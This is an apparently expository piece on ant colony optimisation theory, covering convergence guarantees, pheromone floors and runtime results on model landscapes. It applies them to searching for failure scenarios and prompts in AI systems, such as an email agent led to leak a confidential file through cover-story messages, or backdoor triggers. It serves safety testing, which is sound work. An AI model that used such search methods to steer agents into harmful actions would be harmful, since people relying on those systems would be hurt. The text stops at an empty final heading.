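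Gutjahr's theorem for the graph-based ant system guarantees only that the colony finds the optimum with probability 1 − ε, where ε depends on the number of ants, the evaporation rate and the size of the optimal solution. His first proof required a unique optimal solution with a unique encoding. He removed this condition in *A generalized convergence result for the graph-based ant system metaheuristic* (2003), which shows that the colony converges to one of the optimal solutions with a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

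Running the colony longer does not reduce ε, so the tester has to change the settings. In the isolated example with ρ = 0.2, a 95% chance of ever finding the failure would require about 27 billion ants per round, which amounts to random sampling in the first round. More generally, Manthey and colleagues note that an ant that always chooses uniformly at random reaches the optimum in finite time with probability 1, whereas a colony with constant evaporation and no floor may never reach it.

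### What the pheromone floor guarantees

A fixed pheromone floor restores convergence in value, as Stützle and Dorigo proved in 2002 for colonies that combine a floor with best-so-far updates. The lecture outline *Ant Colony Optimization Theory* explains the proof. Evaporation keeps every pheromone entry below a ceiling and the floor keeps it above zero, so an ant always has some minimum positive probability of choosing each option. Every complete solution therefore has a minimum positive probability too, and a colony that tries often enough will build the optimal one.

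The size of this minimum is easy to work out. Suppose the ceiling is a times the floor, each step has k options, and the ants use no heuristic guidance (with the pheromone exponent α set to 1). The worst case for an ant is a step where the right option is at the floor and the other k − 1 options are all at the ceiling. It then picks the right option with probability 1/(1 + (k − 1)a). For a path of L steps, the probability of making every choice correctly is at least

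(1/(1 + (k − 1)a))^L

With ten options, ten steps and a = 5, this is (1/46)^10, or about 2.4 × 10^−17. Uniform sampling has a probability of 10^−10, about four million times higher than the colony's guaranteed minimum. At one query a second, the colony could take four billion years under this guarantee, compared with 950 years for uniform sampling.

This worst case cannot occur in Max-Min Ant System. Only one ant deposits pheromone per round, so nine options at the same step cannot all stay at the ceiling while the tenth falls to the floor. A more realistic bad case is a colony that has converged on a harmless scenario that differs from the failing one at every step. At each step, one wrong option is at the ceiling, and the right option is at the floor with the other eight. The table includes this case and the ratio of 26 at which a converged colony rebuilds its best scenario 5% of the time.

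| Pheromone at every step | Ceiling as a multiple of the floor | Probability of the right option | Probability of the failing scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options equal | 1 | 1/10 | 10^−10 |
| One wrong option at the ceiling, the rest at the floor | 5 | 1/14 | 3.5 × 10^−12 |
| All nine wrong options at the ceiling | 5 | 1/46 | 2.4 × 10^−17 |
| One wrong option at the ceiling, the rest at the floor | 26 | 1/35 | 3.6 × 10^−16 |
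| All nine wrong options at the ceiling | 26 | 1/235 | 1.9 × 10^−24 |

Even in the realistic bad case, the colony is 29 times less likely than uniform sampling to build the failing scenario at a ratio of 5, and about 280,000 times less likely at a ratio of 26. But the same concentration helps if the colony has converged on a scenario similar to the failing one. If its best scenario differs from the failing one in a single step, an ant at a ratio of 26 builds the failing scenario with a probability of 0.2%, about 20 million times the uniform rate. At that ratio, the two scenarios must share about four steps for the colony to match uniform sampling. A randomly chosen scenario shares one step with the failing one on average, so the colony does better than uniform sampling only if the score guides it part of the way to the failure.

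The formula also shows that the bound is highest at a = 1, when the floor and ceiling are equal and the pheromone has no effect. According to the lecture outline, a smaller ratio of ceiling to floor should in theory make convergence faster, but this often does not hold in practice. The bound is calculated as if the pheromone always favours the wrong choices, so it improves as the pheromone loses influence. In practice the pheromone often favours the right choices, and a tester who removed its influence would lose that benefit.

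Dorigo and Stützle mention convergence proofs for Max-Min Ant System and Ant Colony System, two of the best-performing versions in practice. If the right option is never the top-rated one, an ant following Ant Colony System's greedy rule can pick it only through a random draw, which has a 10% chance of happening at each step. Over ten steps, this multiplies the worst-case probability by another 10^−10. The theorem still holds because the probability stays above zero.

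A tester can get a useful guarantee by letting one ant in ten ignore the pheromone and choose uniformly at random. In the worst case, the search then takes ten times as many queries as random sampling, or about 3 × 10^11 for the email agent.

### Forgetting more slowly over time

A fixed floor rules out convergence in solution, because the ants keep making occasional random choices even after they have found the optimum. In 2002 Gutjahr published two variants that achieve both kinds of convergence by changing a parameter over time. He took the idea from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts many changes for the worse at first and then gradually fewer.

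One variant lowers the floor according to τ_min = c/log(t + 1), where t is the round number and c is a positive constant. The floor approaches zero, so wrong options eventually lose all their pheromone, but it falls very slowly. An ant's chance of making L right choices is at least some constant divided by (log(t + 1))^L. Since (log t)^L eventually grows more slowly than t, and the terms 1/t add up to infinity, these chances also add up to infinity over all rounds. The colony therefore finds the optimum with probability 1.

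The floor only halves between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. Suppose the ceiling stays fixed at 26 times the floor's value at round 1,000. The ceiling has to be about 1,750 times the floor for the ants to rebuild the email agent's best scenario 95% of the time instead of 5%. The colony reaches that ratio after roughly 10^202 rounds.

The other variant has no floor and lowers the evaporation rate instead. Gutjahr's tutorial gives two conditions for it:

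ρ_t ≤ 1 − log t / log(t + 1), and the sum of all ρ_t is infinite.

The first condition keeps pheromone from evaporating too quickly. If ρ_t is as large as this condition allows, an entry without deposits keeps a fraction log t / log(t + 1) of its pheromone in round t. Multiplying these fractions over many rounds cancels all but the first numerator and the last denominator, so the remaining pheromone shrinks only like 1/log t, as the floor does in the other variant. The second condition ensures that the pheromone on wrong choices still disappears eventually. The schedule ρ_t = c/(t log t), with c between 0 and 1, meets both conditions.

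At the fastest rate this allows, an entry that receives no deposits still has a tenth of its pheromone after 1,000 rounds, counting from the second round. At the constant rate of 20% used in the earlier examples, it would fall to a tenth in about ten rounds. Gutjahr treats such schedules as a reference point, the strongest use of past results that still guarantees an optimum in the end. He does not claim that they are always advisable, and suggests that on large problems with many good solutions, giving up the guarantee and exploring a little less may be more efficient.

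Manthey and colleagues proved convergence for a somewhat simpler schedule, ρ(k) = α/k in round k, where α is a constant below 1/(2L). (This α is unrelated to the exponent in the choice rule.) Their schedule eventually allows stronger evaporation than Gutjahr's condition, which limits ρ(k) to roughly 1/(k log k). For the ten-step email scenario, however, α must be below 0.05, so α/k exceeds Gutjahr's limit only after about 500 million rounds.

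With this schedule, convergence in solution is also extremely slow. Once the colony has found the optimum in round m*, an entry outside the optimal path shrinks roughly in proportion to (m*/m)^α, where m is the current round. With α just below 0.05, halving the entry takes about a million times as many rounds as finding the optimum did. If there are several optimal paths, only one keeps its pheromone.

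### A bound on the number of rounds

None of the results so far limits how long a search may take, but Manthey and colleagues derived such a limit for their schedule. Let n be the number of nodes in the construction graph, S the number of ants and L the number of choices in an optimal path.

A graph with n nodes has at most n² edges, so each edge starts with at least 1/n² of the pheromone. After i rounds without a deposit, an edge still has at least the share P_i of its starting value, where P_i is the product of the terms 1 − α/k for k from 1 to i. The pheromone on the edges leaving a node never adds up to more than 1, so an ant takes an edge with a probability at least equal to the edge's pheromone. It therefore follows the whole optimal path with a probability of at least (P_i/n²)^L. Combining all ants and rounds, the probability that every ant misses the optimum for m rounds is at most

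exp(−(S/n^(2L)) · Σ P_i^L), with i running from 1 to m − 1.

Manthey and colleagues then show that P_i is at least e^(−2α) · i^(−2α). Since 2αL is below 1, the sum grows at least in proportion to m^(1 − 2αL). To keep the probability of a miss below ε, it is enough that

m^(1 − 2αL) ≥ C · (n^(2L)/S) · ln(1/ε)

for some constant C. Their theorem as printed has an unspecified constant c in the exponent where the proof gives α, apparently a misprint. The required number of rounds grows at least as fast as n^(2L), and faster when α is larger. With α = 1/(4L), for example, it grows like n^(4L).

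The email agent's graph has 101 nodes, one for each event at each step plus a starting node. With ten ants, a 5% risk of missing the failure and α close to zero, the bound is about 4 × 10^39 rounds. It rises to about 10^79 rounds when α = 0.025.

These numbers do not show that the colony is slow, because the bound can be far too high. If α is zero, the pheromone never changes, so the colony samples at random and needs about 3 × 10^9 rounds of ten queries. The bound is too high by a factor of 10^30 in this case, because it allows for each edge on the right path having a probability of only 1/n², or about one in 10,000, when the actual probability is one in ten. It also takes no account of deposits that might favour the right choices. The bound is the same whether the score rises with each right step or gives no signal until the data leaks, although in the first case a tester who varied one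 step at a time would need at most 91 queries.

A general proof could hardly guarantee much more. Gutjahr cites Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all black-box search methods perform equally well on average over all possible scoring functions. A method that beats random sampling on one function must therefore do worse than random sampling on another, so a theorem that covers every possible failure score cannot show that an ant colony is faster. To prove that it is faster, researchers have to assume something about how the score relates to the choices, as they have done for shortest-path problems.

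### What changes when the tested system is an AI model

The classic proofs assume that a solution always gets the same score. When a language model samples its answers, a scenario's score can vary between runs, so one run of each is not enough to tell which of two scenarios is better. Gutjahr describes a version of ACO that repeatedly runs the presumed best solution and a new one in every round, then keeps the one with the higher average score. For the proof to hold, the number of runs per solution in each round has to grow at least in proportion to the round number. If both solutions get t runs in round t, the comparisons alone take about a million queries over 1,000 rounds.

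Even then, the search converges to the solution with the best average score, which may not be the one a safety tester wants. Suppose one scenario makes the agent leak data in 1% of runs. Those runs score 1 and the rest score 0, so the scenario's average is 0.01. In another scenario, the agent always drafts a suspicious email but never sends it, and every run scores 0.3. The search will converge to the second scenario, even though the draft is harmless. To avoid overlooking the leak, the tester can record every failing run separately, whatever the averages are.

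Randomness affects convergence in value much less, as long as there is a fixed floor and one observed failure is enough. The floor argument doesn't depend on the score, so it holds even if the score is noisy or badly designed. If the failing scenario causes a leak in 1% of runs, the minimum probability of observing a leak per query is 100 times smaller than if it leaked every time.

The proofs also assume a finite construction graph that contains the optimum. A pheromone floor does not help ants find a failure that the encoding leaves out, such as a braking failure that lies between two of the distances they can choose. Conversations have no natural maximum length, so the tester has to set one. A limit of 11 turns would have excluded half of the unsafe conversations that Asif and colleagues traced. The rules that remove impossible events can also exclude a failure, as can any heuristic guidance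 that rates an event at zero. The archive method for continuous settings has no pheromone table, so the floor argument does not apply to it. Its chance of drawing any exact value is zero, so a proof would have to consider the size of the failure region instead.

*Ant Colony Optimization Theory* limits its theorems to static problems, in which a solution's score does not change during the search. A company may update its model, its system prompt or a connected tool halfway through a test, and the best-so-far scenario may then have a score from the old version. A fixed pheromone floor still gives every scenario a minimum probability of being tried on the new version, but earlier queries no longer count towards finding a failure in it. If the schedule lowers evaporation over time, the pheromone left by old results would also take much longer to fade.

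Finally, all these theorems allow unlimited time, but real tests have a limited budget. With a million queries, uniform sampling has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the email agent's failure. For a colony whose ceiling is five times its floor, the floor argument guarantees a chance of only about 2 × 10^−11 with the same number of queries. The colony's actual chance may be far higher than either figure, but only if the score leads the ants towards the failure, which the convergence proofs do not assume.

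## How long does the search take on different landscapes?

To prove that an ant colony is fast, researchers usually pick a simple scoring function and work out how many queries the search needs on average before it first tries the best solution. This is called runtime analysis. The scoring function is called a landscape because high scores resemble high ground. These landscapes are much simpler than any AI system, but each one isolates a reason why a failure might be hard to find.

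*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) sets out the model behind these results. The search submits a candidate, receives its score and uses all the scores so far to choose the next candidate. The runtime is the number of queries up to and including the one that submits the first optimal candidate. Computation between queries is not counted. A runtime of O(n²) grows no faster than n², apart from a constant factor, and a runtime of Ω(n²) grows at least that fast.

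A search algorithm that suits its landscape can be exponentially faster than a general-purpose one. Lehre had language models design search algorithms for eight kinds of problem and prove their runtimes in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Twelve of 15 runs with frontier models produced a proven bound, and nine of these bounds were polynomial without relying on uncounted offline computation. On one problem, CycleUncover, the new algorithm needs O(n²) queries, while a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many.

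That standard algorithm, the (1+1) EA, is also the usual baseline for ant colonies. It keeps one solution, changes each of its n bits with probability 1/n, and keeps the result unless it is worse. Most of the theory covers bit strings like these, which correspond to scenarios with n steps and two options per step. Some recent work allows more options. For example, the 2025 paper *Improved Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm* tightens the runtime bounds for a relative of ACO that also stores a probability for each option at each position.

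### A smooth slope

The simplest landscape, OneMax, counts the bits that are 1. In a test, every right step would raise the failure score by the same amount, whatever the other steps are. With 100 steps, only one scenario in about 10^30 has them all right and produces the failure, but the search can work towards it by following increases in the score.

*Simple Max-Min Ant Systems and the Optimization of Linear Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Kötzing, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) analyses a colony with one ant per round and best-so-far updates. The two pheromone entries at each step add up to 1, and each stays between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. If the best solution stays the same for (ln n)/ρ rounds, every entry reaches one of these limits, because (1 − ρ)^((ln n)/ρ) is at most 1/n. An ant then copies the best solution and changes each step with probability 1/n, as the (1+1) EA does.

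This gives a simple bound on the runtime on OneMax. Suppose the best scenario so far has i right steps. Once the pheromone has reached its limits, an ant has a probability of at least (n − i)/(en) of correcting one of the n − i wrong steps and keeping everything else. The colony therefore spends at most (ln n)/ρ + en/(n − i) rounds on average before it improves on this scenario. For n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, summing over all i from 0 to n − 1 gives a bound of about 4,600 rounds of waiting for the pheromone and 1,400 rounds of waiting for improvements, or 6,000 queries in total.

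Steps rarely carry equal weight in real scores. In a linear function, each right step adds its own fixed amount. BinVal is an extreme case, in which each step counts for more than all later steps together. A linear function can have 2^n different values, so adding up a waiting time for every value would give a bound too large to be useful. Kötzing and colleagues grouped the solutions by their heaviest wrong step, which leaves only about n groups, and proved a runtime of O((n³ log n)/ρ) for every linear function.

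This bound is much weaker than the O(n log n) bound known for the (1+1) EA. It shows that ants search well for a rare failure if the score is informative, but not that pheromone works better than making small changes to the best scenario so far. In experiments by Kötzing and colleagues, the runtime for a fixed n grew at most in proportion to 1/ρ.

Evaporation that is too slow can make the search take exponential time even on this easy landscape. Neumann and Witt (2006) studied the 1-ANT, which updates its pheromone only when an ant finds a solution at least as good as the best one, in *Runtime Analysis of a Simple Ant Colony Optimization Algorithm*. If the evaporation rate ρ is about 1/3 or more, the 1-ANT behaves exactly like the (1+1) EA. If ρ is 0, it samples at random and needs 2^n queries on average to solve OneMax. The runtime changes from polynomial to exponential at around ρ = 1/n.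 For ρ = O(n^−(1+ε)) with some constant ε > 0, the runtime is almost certainly at least 2^Ω(n^(ε/3)).

The best scenario then improves faster than the pheromone can adapt. With 10,000 steps, for example, random ants get 5,000 steps right on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the best scenario has 5,200 right steps, only about one ant in 30,000 matches it. Its deposit barely changes the pheromone when ρ is tiny, so most ants still get about 5,000 steps right. Once the best scenario has 5,300 right steps, only one ant in a billion matches it, and the updates practically stop.

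The Max-Min Ant Systems above avoid this problem because they reinforce the best solution in every round, even when it has not improved. A tester using slow evaporation should therefore check how often the program deposits pheromone. Attiratanasunthron and Fakcharoenphol, in *A running time analysis of an Ant Colony Optimization algorithm*, also proved a bound of O((n² log n)/ρ) rounds for a version with several ants on OneMax.

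### An isolated target

On the Needle landscape, one solution scores 1 and all others score 0. This landscape represents an isolated failure, such as a backdoor that only an exact phrase can activate.

A miss rules out only one candidate, as in the email example when the score records only whether the system failed. Any black-box method therefore needs at least about 2^n/2 queries on average to find a single failure hidden at random among 2^n candidates. For 30 steps (n = 30), that is about 540 million queries.

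An ant colony can do much worse than this if it replaces its best scenario only when it finds a better one, because it then keeps reinforcing the first scenario it tried. Kötzing and colleagues mention a version that also accepts equally good scenarios, which lets the colony leave its first scenario and wander across a flat landscape. The lower bound for all black-box methods still applies to this version.

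A larger failure region helps much more. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (Doerr and Kelley, 2024) studies a needle that includes every n-bit string with at most k wrong bits. The search changes one random bit at a time and keeps the result unless it is worse. If k is small compared with n, the search needs about 2^n/C(n, k) steps, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits from n.

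Local search takes about 1.1 billion steps on average to find a 30-bit target, but 350,000 if up to three bits can be wrong, according to the exact formula of Doerr and Kelley. Random sampling needs only about 240,000 queries when the same three errors are allowed, so local search is no better than guessing, and all of the improvement comes from the larger target. A backdoor that responds to many variants of its trigger is therefore easier to find with either method.

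### A gap before the target

Sometimes the score rises as scenarios get closer to a failure, then drops just before it. Suppose each suspicious event brings the email agent closer to leaking data, but an alarm stops the agent once nearly all of these events have occurred. Only the complete set of events disables the alarm. The highest-scoring harmless scenarios then have just too few events to trigger the alarm, and adding another of these events lowers the score, so the failure is isolated only over the last few choices.

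*An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Bambury, Bultel and Doerr, 2022) describes the Jump landscape as OneMax with a valley of low scores around the optimum. Apart from the optimum, solutions with k wrong bits score highest. Solutions with between 1 and k − 1 wrong bits are in the valley, where scores fall closer to the optimum. The (1+1) EA easily reaches a solution with k wrong bits, but then it has to correct all of them in one step. The average number of queries this takes is proportional to n^k, and is about 260 million for n = 100 and k = 4.

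Benbaki, Benomar and Doerr (2021) proved in *A rigorous runtime analysis of the 2-MMASib on jump functions* that an ant colony can be much faster. Two ants walk in each round, and the better one deposits pheromone (an iteration-best update). The colony needs only O(n ln n) queries if k is at most a small constant times ln n and the evaporation rate ρ is proportional to 1/(√n ln n). Ignoring the constant of proportionality, ρ is about 0.02 for n = 100 and 0.001 for n = 10,000.

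The colony succeeds because its ants do not all start from a single best solution. Suppose an ant has a 94% chance of choosing the right option at each of 100 steps. It then makes six wrong choices on average. About 14% of ants make between one and three wrong choices and land in the valley, while one in 490 makes none and finds the failure. Because the pheromone has not reached its limits, an ant can get all 100 steps right without first passing through a scenario in the valley.

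The pheromone also has to reach this state, even though ants in the valley get low scores. With k = 4 and the same probabilities, the better of two ants makes 5.7 wrong choices on average, slightly fewer than a single ant's six, so the deposits still favour the right options. Evaporation has to be slow so that all 100 steps can improve together. If it were fast, some steps would settle on a wrong option early, and the colony would face the same jump as the (1+1) EA.

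Wider gaps are harder because the ants have to stay further from the target. If they make 20 wrong choices out of 100 on average, only about one ant in five billion gets every step right. The theorem of Benbaki and colleagues does not cover gaps wider than a small multiple of ln n. For the compact genetic algorithm, a related method that also samples from stored probabilities, Bambury and colleagues cite a runtime of O(n log n + 2^O(k)). When the gap is wider than about log n, the second term dominates and the bound grows exponentially with the width of the gap.

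Other methods can also cross gaps quickly. Bambury and colleagues cite one that keeps several separate populations and combines three solutions by majority vote. It needs O(n log n) queries for gaps almost as wide as √n, much wider than the ants' theorem allows. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) covers a genetic algorithm that, with suitable settings, escapes from a local optimum in (n/k)^(k/2) · e^O(k) queries. That number is still exponential in k for wide gaps, but it is far smaller than n^k. Beating the (1+1) EA on Jump is therefore weak evidence for choosing ants over another method.

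Jump also has a symmetry that makes the search easier. Near misses can have their k wrong steps anywhere, so when the search combines many of them, the right option is the most common one at each step. If every near miss of an AI agent had the same four wrong steps, combining them would only reinforce the mistake. In another respect, Jump may be too hard. Bambury and colleagues suspect that real local optima seldom require a jump straight to the optimum, so they propose a version in which the valley ends before it. If the local optimum has 16 wrong bits and the valley is six steps wide, there are C(16, 6) = 8,008 nearest exits instead of one.

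### A deep target

Finding a shortest path resembles finding a deep failure, because how good an early choice is depends on the choices that follow. An ant that takes the right first turn but then makes a mistake may return with a worse path than one that took a wrong first turn. If all ants start at the same node, as they do in the standard Max-Min Ant System, the colony can take exponential time to find the shortest path. According to Manthey and colleagues, Attiratanasunthron and Fakcharoenphol constructed a graph on which this happens, although ordinary shortest-path algorithms solve it quickly.

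The n-ANT algorithm starts one ant at every node. Each ant looks for a path to the target and updates only the pheromone on the edges that leave its starting node. On a graph with n nodes, m edges and no cycles, this takes O((n² m log n)/ρ) rounds on average. Each round has n ants, so the number of walks is n times the number of rounds.

The colony learns the path backwards from the target. Ants next to the target soon find the right last edge, and their pheromone makes later ants more likely to use it. An ant one step further away then needs to find only one new edge, because pheromone already marks the rest of the path. In a ten-step scenario with ten options per step and no score until the failure, a tester who could start ants before each step on the right path would need roughly 100 trials (10 + 10 + … + 10), plus some for the ants' random deviations, instead of about 10^10 (10 × 10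 × … × 10).

To do this with an AI agent, the tester would save the state of the simulated environment at intermediate points and start ants from there. For Rahman and colleagues' agent that deleted a valuable directory, the tester could start from a state where the disk is already full and the directory has no backup. Each query would also take less compute because the runs would be shorter.

A test has far more possible starting points than a road map, because a language model reads the whole conversation. Two histories that lead to the same files and messages can still lead to different behaviour, whereas a traveller's route to a node on a map does not affect the rest of the journey. After five steps with ten options each, the email agent may have any of 100,000 histories, so the tester has to group them by a few facts that seem important. Three yes-or-no facts, such as whether a backup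 exists, give only eight groups, but they may leave out what causes the failure.

A saved state may also be impossible to reach in normal use, especially if the tester wrote the agent's earlier replies by hand. A failure found from such a state is unconfirmed until the tester reproduces it from the normal starting point. States from recorded runs are safer, since the system has reached them before.

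Changing the evaporation rate over time can undo the benefit of starting ants everywhere. Manthey and colleagues combined n-ANT with the two schedules that guarantee convergence in the long run. In one version, evaporation in round m decreases like α/m^β, for constants α and β. For every n of at least 3, they constructed a graph on which this version takes 2^Ω(√n) rounds. In the other, evaporation stays constant and the pheromone floor falls in proportion to 1/log(m + 1). With suitable constants, this version takes O(n⁴ ln n + (n/ρ) ln n) rounds on average.

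A plausible reason is that early mistakes become harder to correct as the search goes on. When evaporation is α/m in round m, the round number must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α) before an unwanted pheromone entry halves. If the pheromone at each node can be corrected only after the pheromone at the next node, these factors multiply along the path. With constant evaporation, each correction takes about the same number of rounds, however late it comes.

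For small graphs, the difference matters less than these formulas suggest. If all hidden constants were 1, 2^√n would exceed n⁴ ln n only beyond about 2,300 nodes. The result is still a good reason to prefer a falling floor for long searches, where the colony may need to revise what it learned early.

### A masked target

Pheromone can also lead ants away from the best solution. Researchers call this deception and distinguish two causes. First-order deception comes from the problem itself, when the best solution consists of choices that usually give poor results. Second-order deception comes from the search algorithm, for example from its encoding.

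A made-up three-step test illustrates first-order deception. At each step, the tester either asks the email agent directly for a confidential file or adds to a cover story. Three cover-story messages make the agent leak the file, which scores 1. Otherwise the agent only drafts a suspicious email, and the score is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 for one, two or three direct requests.

When ants choose at random, scenarios with a direct request at a given step score 0.6 on average, while those with a cover-story message at that step score 0.55. If ants deposit pheromone in proportion to the score, the trail therefore comes to favour direct requests. Once ants choose direct requests 60% of the time, the gap widens, with averages of 0.66 and 0.52. With only eight scenarios, the colony will probably still find the leak by chance. With ten steps and the same pattern, the chance that an ant finds it by choosing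 only cover-story messages is one in 1,024 at the start, one in 9,500 when direct requests reach 60%, and one in ten billion when they reach 90%.

Chen and Sun (2008), in *Convergence of ant colony optimization on first-order deceptive systems*, proved that ants can reach the optimum on one class of deceptive problems even without a pheromone floor, but that they do not settle on it. A tester would usually do better to change the score, for instance by giving no credit for drafts that the agent never sends.

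Blum and Dorigo (2005) studied second-order deception, in which the pheromone model or the way ants build solutions makes results worse over time. Blum's 2005 tutorial on ant colony optimisation gives a small example. Four edges in a row have weights 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the task is to choose two neighbouring edges with the lowest total weight. The left and right pairs each weigh 3, and the middle pair weighs 4.

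An ant first picks any of the four edges, then one of its neighbours. With equal pheromone, it builds the left pair with probability 3/8, the right pair with 3/8 and the middle pair with 1/4. Suppose each ant deposits pheromone equal to one divided by the cost of its solution, which is 3 for the left and right pairs and 4 for the middle pair. An outer edge then receives 3/8 × 1/3 = 0.125 per ant on average. A middle edge receives the same amount from the left or right pair, plus 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625 from the middle pair, for a total of 0.1875. Each middle edge therefore gets 50% more pheromone than an outer one, although the two middle edges together form the worst solution.

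If these average deposits replace the old pheromone completely, the probability of the worst pair rises from 25% to 36% in one round, then to 42% in the next, and eventually approaches 54%. This happens even though the ants follow the pheromone correctly and every deposit reflects the true cost. Each middle edge belongs to two solutions and each outer edge to only one, so the pheromone partly measures how often an edge appears.

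The same thing can happen when a tester excludes impossible events from the construction graph. An incoming message may fit into almost any scenario, while "the agent opens the attachment" requires an earlier message with an attachment. The incoming message then appears in more valid scenarios and collects more pheromone, even if it has nothing to do with the failure. Blum calls a search competition-balanced if, at every decision, each permitted option belongs to the same number of complete solutions, counting a solution once for each order in which it can be built. An unbalanced search may or may not suffer from this bias. Blum also reports that Ant System does not have this harmful bias on problems without constraints.

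A tester can check for this problem by plotting each round's average failure score. If the average falls for a long time while the tested system stays the same, the encoding is a likely cause. A rising average does not rule out first-order deception, since in the cover-story example the average rises as the ants move away from the leak.

| Landscape | Kind of failure | Result | Meaning for testing |
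|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slope (OneMax, linear functions) | Rare, with an informative score | O((n³ log n)/ρ) for simple Max-Min Ant Systems; exponential for the 1-ANT if ρ is far enough below 1/n | Ants can find very rare failures, but so can simpler methods |
| Single point (Needle) | Isolated | About 2^n/2 queries on average for the best black-box method | Use outside information or look for a larger failure region |
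| Gap before the target (Jump) | Isolated over the last few choices | O(n log n) with two ants, slow evaporation and a gap of at most a small constant times ln n | Use iteration-best updates and keep the pheromone away from its limits |
| Shortest paths | Deep | Exponential on some graphs from one start; O((n² m log n)/ρ) rounds with an ant at every node | Start some runs from saved intermediate states |
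| First-order deception | Masked by the score | Ants can reach the optimum in one class of problems, without a useful time limit | Change the score so that harmless behaviour earns less |
| Second-order deception | Masked by the encoding | Average quality can fall over time | Check whether some options appear in more valid scenarios than others |

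## What goes wrong when the input is a long discrete sequence?

The email agent's test scenarios offer ten options per step, and most of the runtime proofs allow only two. A text prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and a language model's vocabulary can contain 100,000 of them, so each step has far more options. If ants build prompts token by token, most of the pheromone table stays empty, the table cannot record which tokens work only in combination, and a few lucky scores can mislead the whole colony. Some of these problems would affect any black-box search, while others come from the pheromone table.

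### A table that stays mostly empty

A 20-token prompt needs 2 million pheromone values, one for each of 100,000 possible tokens at each position. Each query uses 20 of these values, so 10,000 queries use at most 200,000 and leave at least 90% untried. If the ants choose uniformly, about 95% of the values they try are used only once. By comparison, 1,000 queries on the email agent use each of its 100 values 100 times on average.

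The problem is that all untried tokens at a position have the same pheromone, so the table gives ants no reason to try one before another. Memory is not a problem, since the table's 2 million numbers take up little space and a program needs to store only the values that ants have used.

A single deposit also changes a token's probability either too little or too much. Suppose each of 100,000 tokens starts with pheromone 1, evaporation is 20% and each token in a good prompt receives 0.6. One deposit raises a token's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 57,000, and it would take 47 such rounds in a row to reach 50%. The simplified colonies used in the convergence proofs instead move a fixed share of all pheromone to the rewarded choice. If that share is 20%, one deposit gives the token a 20% chance, and the other 19 tokens in the prompt get the same increase whether or not they contributed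 to the score.

Trail limits don't solve this. For a converged colony to rebuild its best 20-token prompt 5% of the time, the upper limit must be about 620,000 times the lower one. Each alternative token then has about a one in 720,000 chance of being chosen at a given position, so 10,000 more queries would have only a 1.4% chance of trying a particular alternative there.

A large vocabulary is a problem for other black-box methods too. A search that changes one token at a time needs 2 million queries to try every alternative once. But a pheromone table also treats tokens as unrelated labels. If "forward the file" brings an agent closer to leaking data, the pheromone on "send the document" stays the same, whereas a language model that writes the test prompts can try the related wording next. Adding one word at the start of a prompt also moves every later token to a position where the table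 has no record of it. Storing pheromone for each ordered pair of adjacent tokens would avoid this problem, but it needs 10 billion values.

### Tokens that work only together

Suppose a scenario has two steps, each with options A and B, and the tested system fails only if both steps use the same option. The failing scenarios are AA and BB.

With pheromone on the nodes, the table has four values, one for each option at each step. At first, half of the scenarios containing each option fail, so the average deposits favour neither option until chance breaks the tie. Once 60% of ants choose A at step 1, A at step 2 leads to a failure 60% of the time and B only 40%, so the deposits push the colony towards AA. The ants find a failure, but the table cannot store both AA and BB. To build them equally often, the ants would have to choose each option half the time at both steps, which would make half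 of their scenarios harmless.

Doerr and Krejca (2023), in *Bivariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms Can Find an Exponential Number of Optima*, turned this case into a test function. They divide a string of n bits into n/2 pairs, and the score counts the pairs whose two bits are equal. This gives 2^(n/2) best solutions, or about 10^30 for 200 bits. They proved that no model with one independent probability per position can represent them well, which covers ants that follow node pheromone alone. If q is the average probability of a 1 within a pair, its two bits agree with a probability of at most 1 − 2q(1 − q). Multiplying over all pairs, the probability of a best solution is at most

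exp(−Σ 2q(1 − q)).

This probability is tiny unless nearly every q is close to 0 or 1. The model therefore either samples best solutions very rarely or produces almost all its samples within a distance proportional to ln n of a single string.

Pheromone on arcs between neighbouring steps solves the two-step case, because AA and BB can have high values while AB and BA have low ones. Doerr and Krejca tested a related method called MIMIC, which arranges the positions in a chain and stores each position's probabilities given the one before it. In 100 runs for each length from 50 to 200 bits, it typically found between 10,000 and 45,000 different best solutions per run. It also inferred the chain's order from its samples, and every run ended with the paired bits next to each other. At 200 bits, though, each round used about 12,700 queries, and the run they show in detail lasted 14 rounds, for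 a total of about 178,000.

An ordinary ant colony does not rearrange its steps. Suppose the system fails if steps 1 and 3 use the same option and step 2 is a particular event C. Every successful ant passes through C, and the arcs leaving C have the same pheromone whether the ant chose A or B at step 1. Storing pheromone on arcs then works no better than storing it on nodes. The tester also has to store pheromone for pairs of choices at distant steps, so that an ant at step 3 can look up which option goes with its choice at step 1.

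Storing pheromone on pairs of choices has limits too. Suppose a scenario has three steps, each either A or B, and the system fails whenever an even number of steps use B. The failing scenarios are AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA. For any two steps, each combination of options appears in exactly one of these scenarios, so on average no pair receives more pheromone than another. The table below shows how many failing scenarios a colony can keep building without also building harmless ones, if unwanted choices have almost no pheromone and an ant multiplies the pair values that apply.

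| Condition for failure | Pheromone on nodes | On arcs between neighbours | On all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 are equal | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Steps 1 and 3 are equal, with C at step 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| An even number of three steps use B | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Pair tables are impractical for prompts built token by token. Twenty positions form 190 pairs, each with 10 billion possible token combinations, so the tables would hold 1.9 trillion values. Ten thousand queries would use at most one in a million of them.

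If the score changes only when the whole combination is right, it gives no black-box method any guidance. After a partial success, a search that keeps complete prompts and changes one token at a time preserves the combinations it has found, while storing separate pheromone values loses them. Ants can also modify a complete solution. In *Beyond Static Priors* (Tran, Vu and Ma, 2026), each ant starts from the best route so far and makes at most 12 changes. A tester could do the same with prompts without extra queries, although the ants would then stay close to one prompt.

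### Lucky scores

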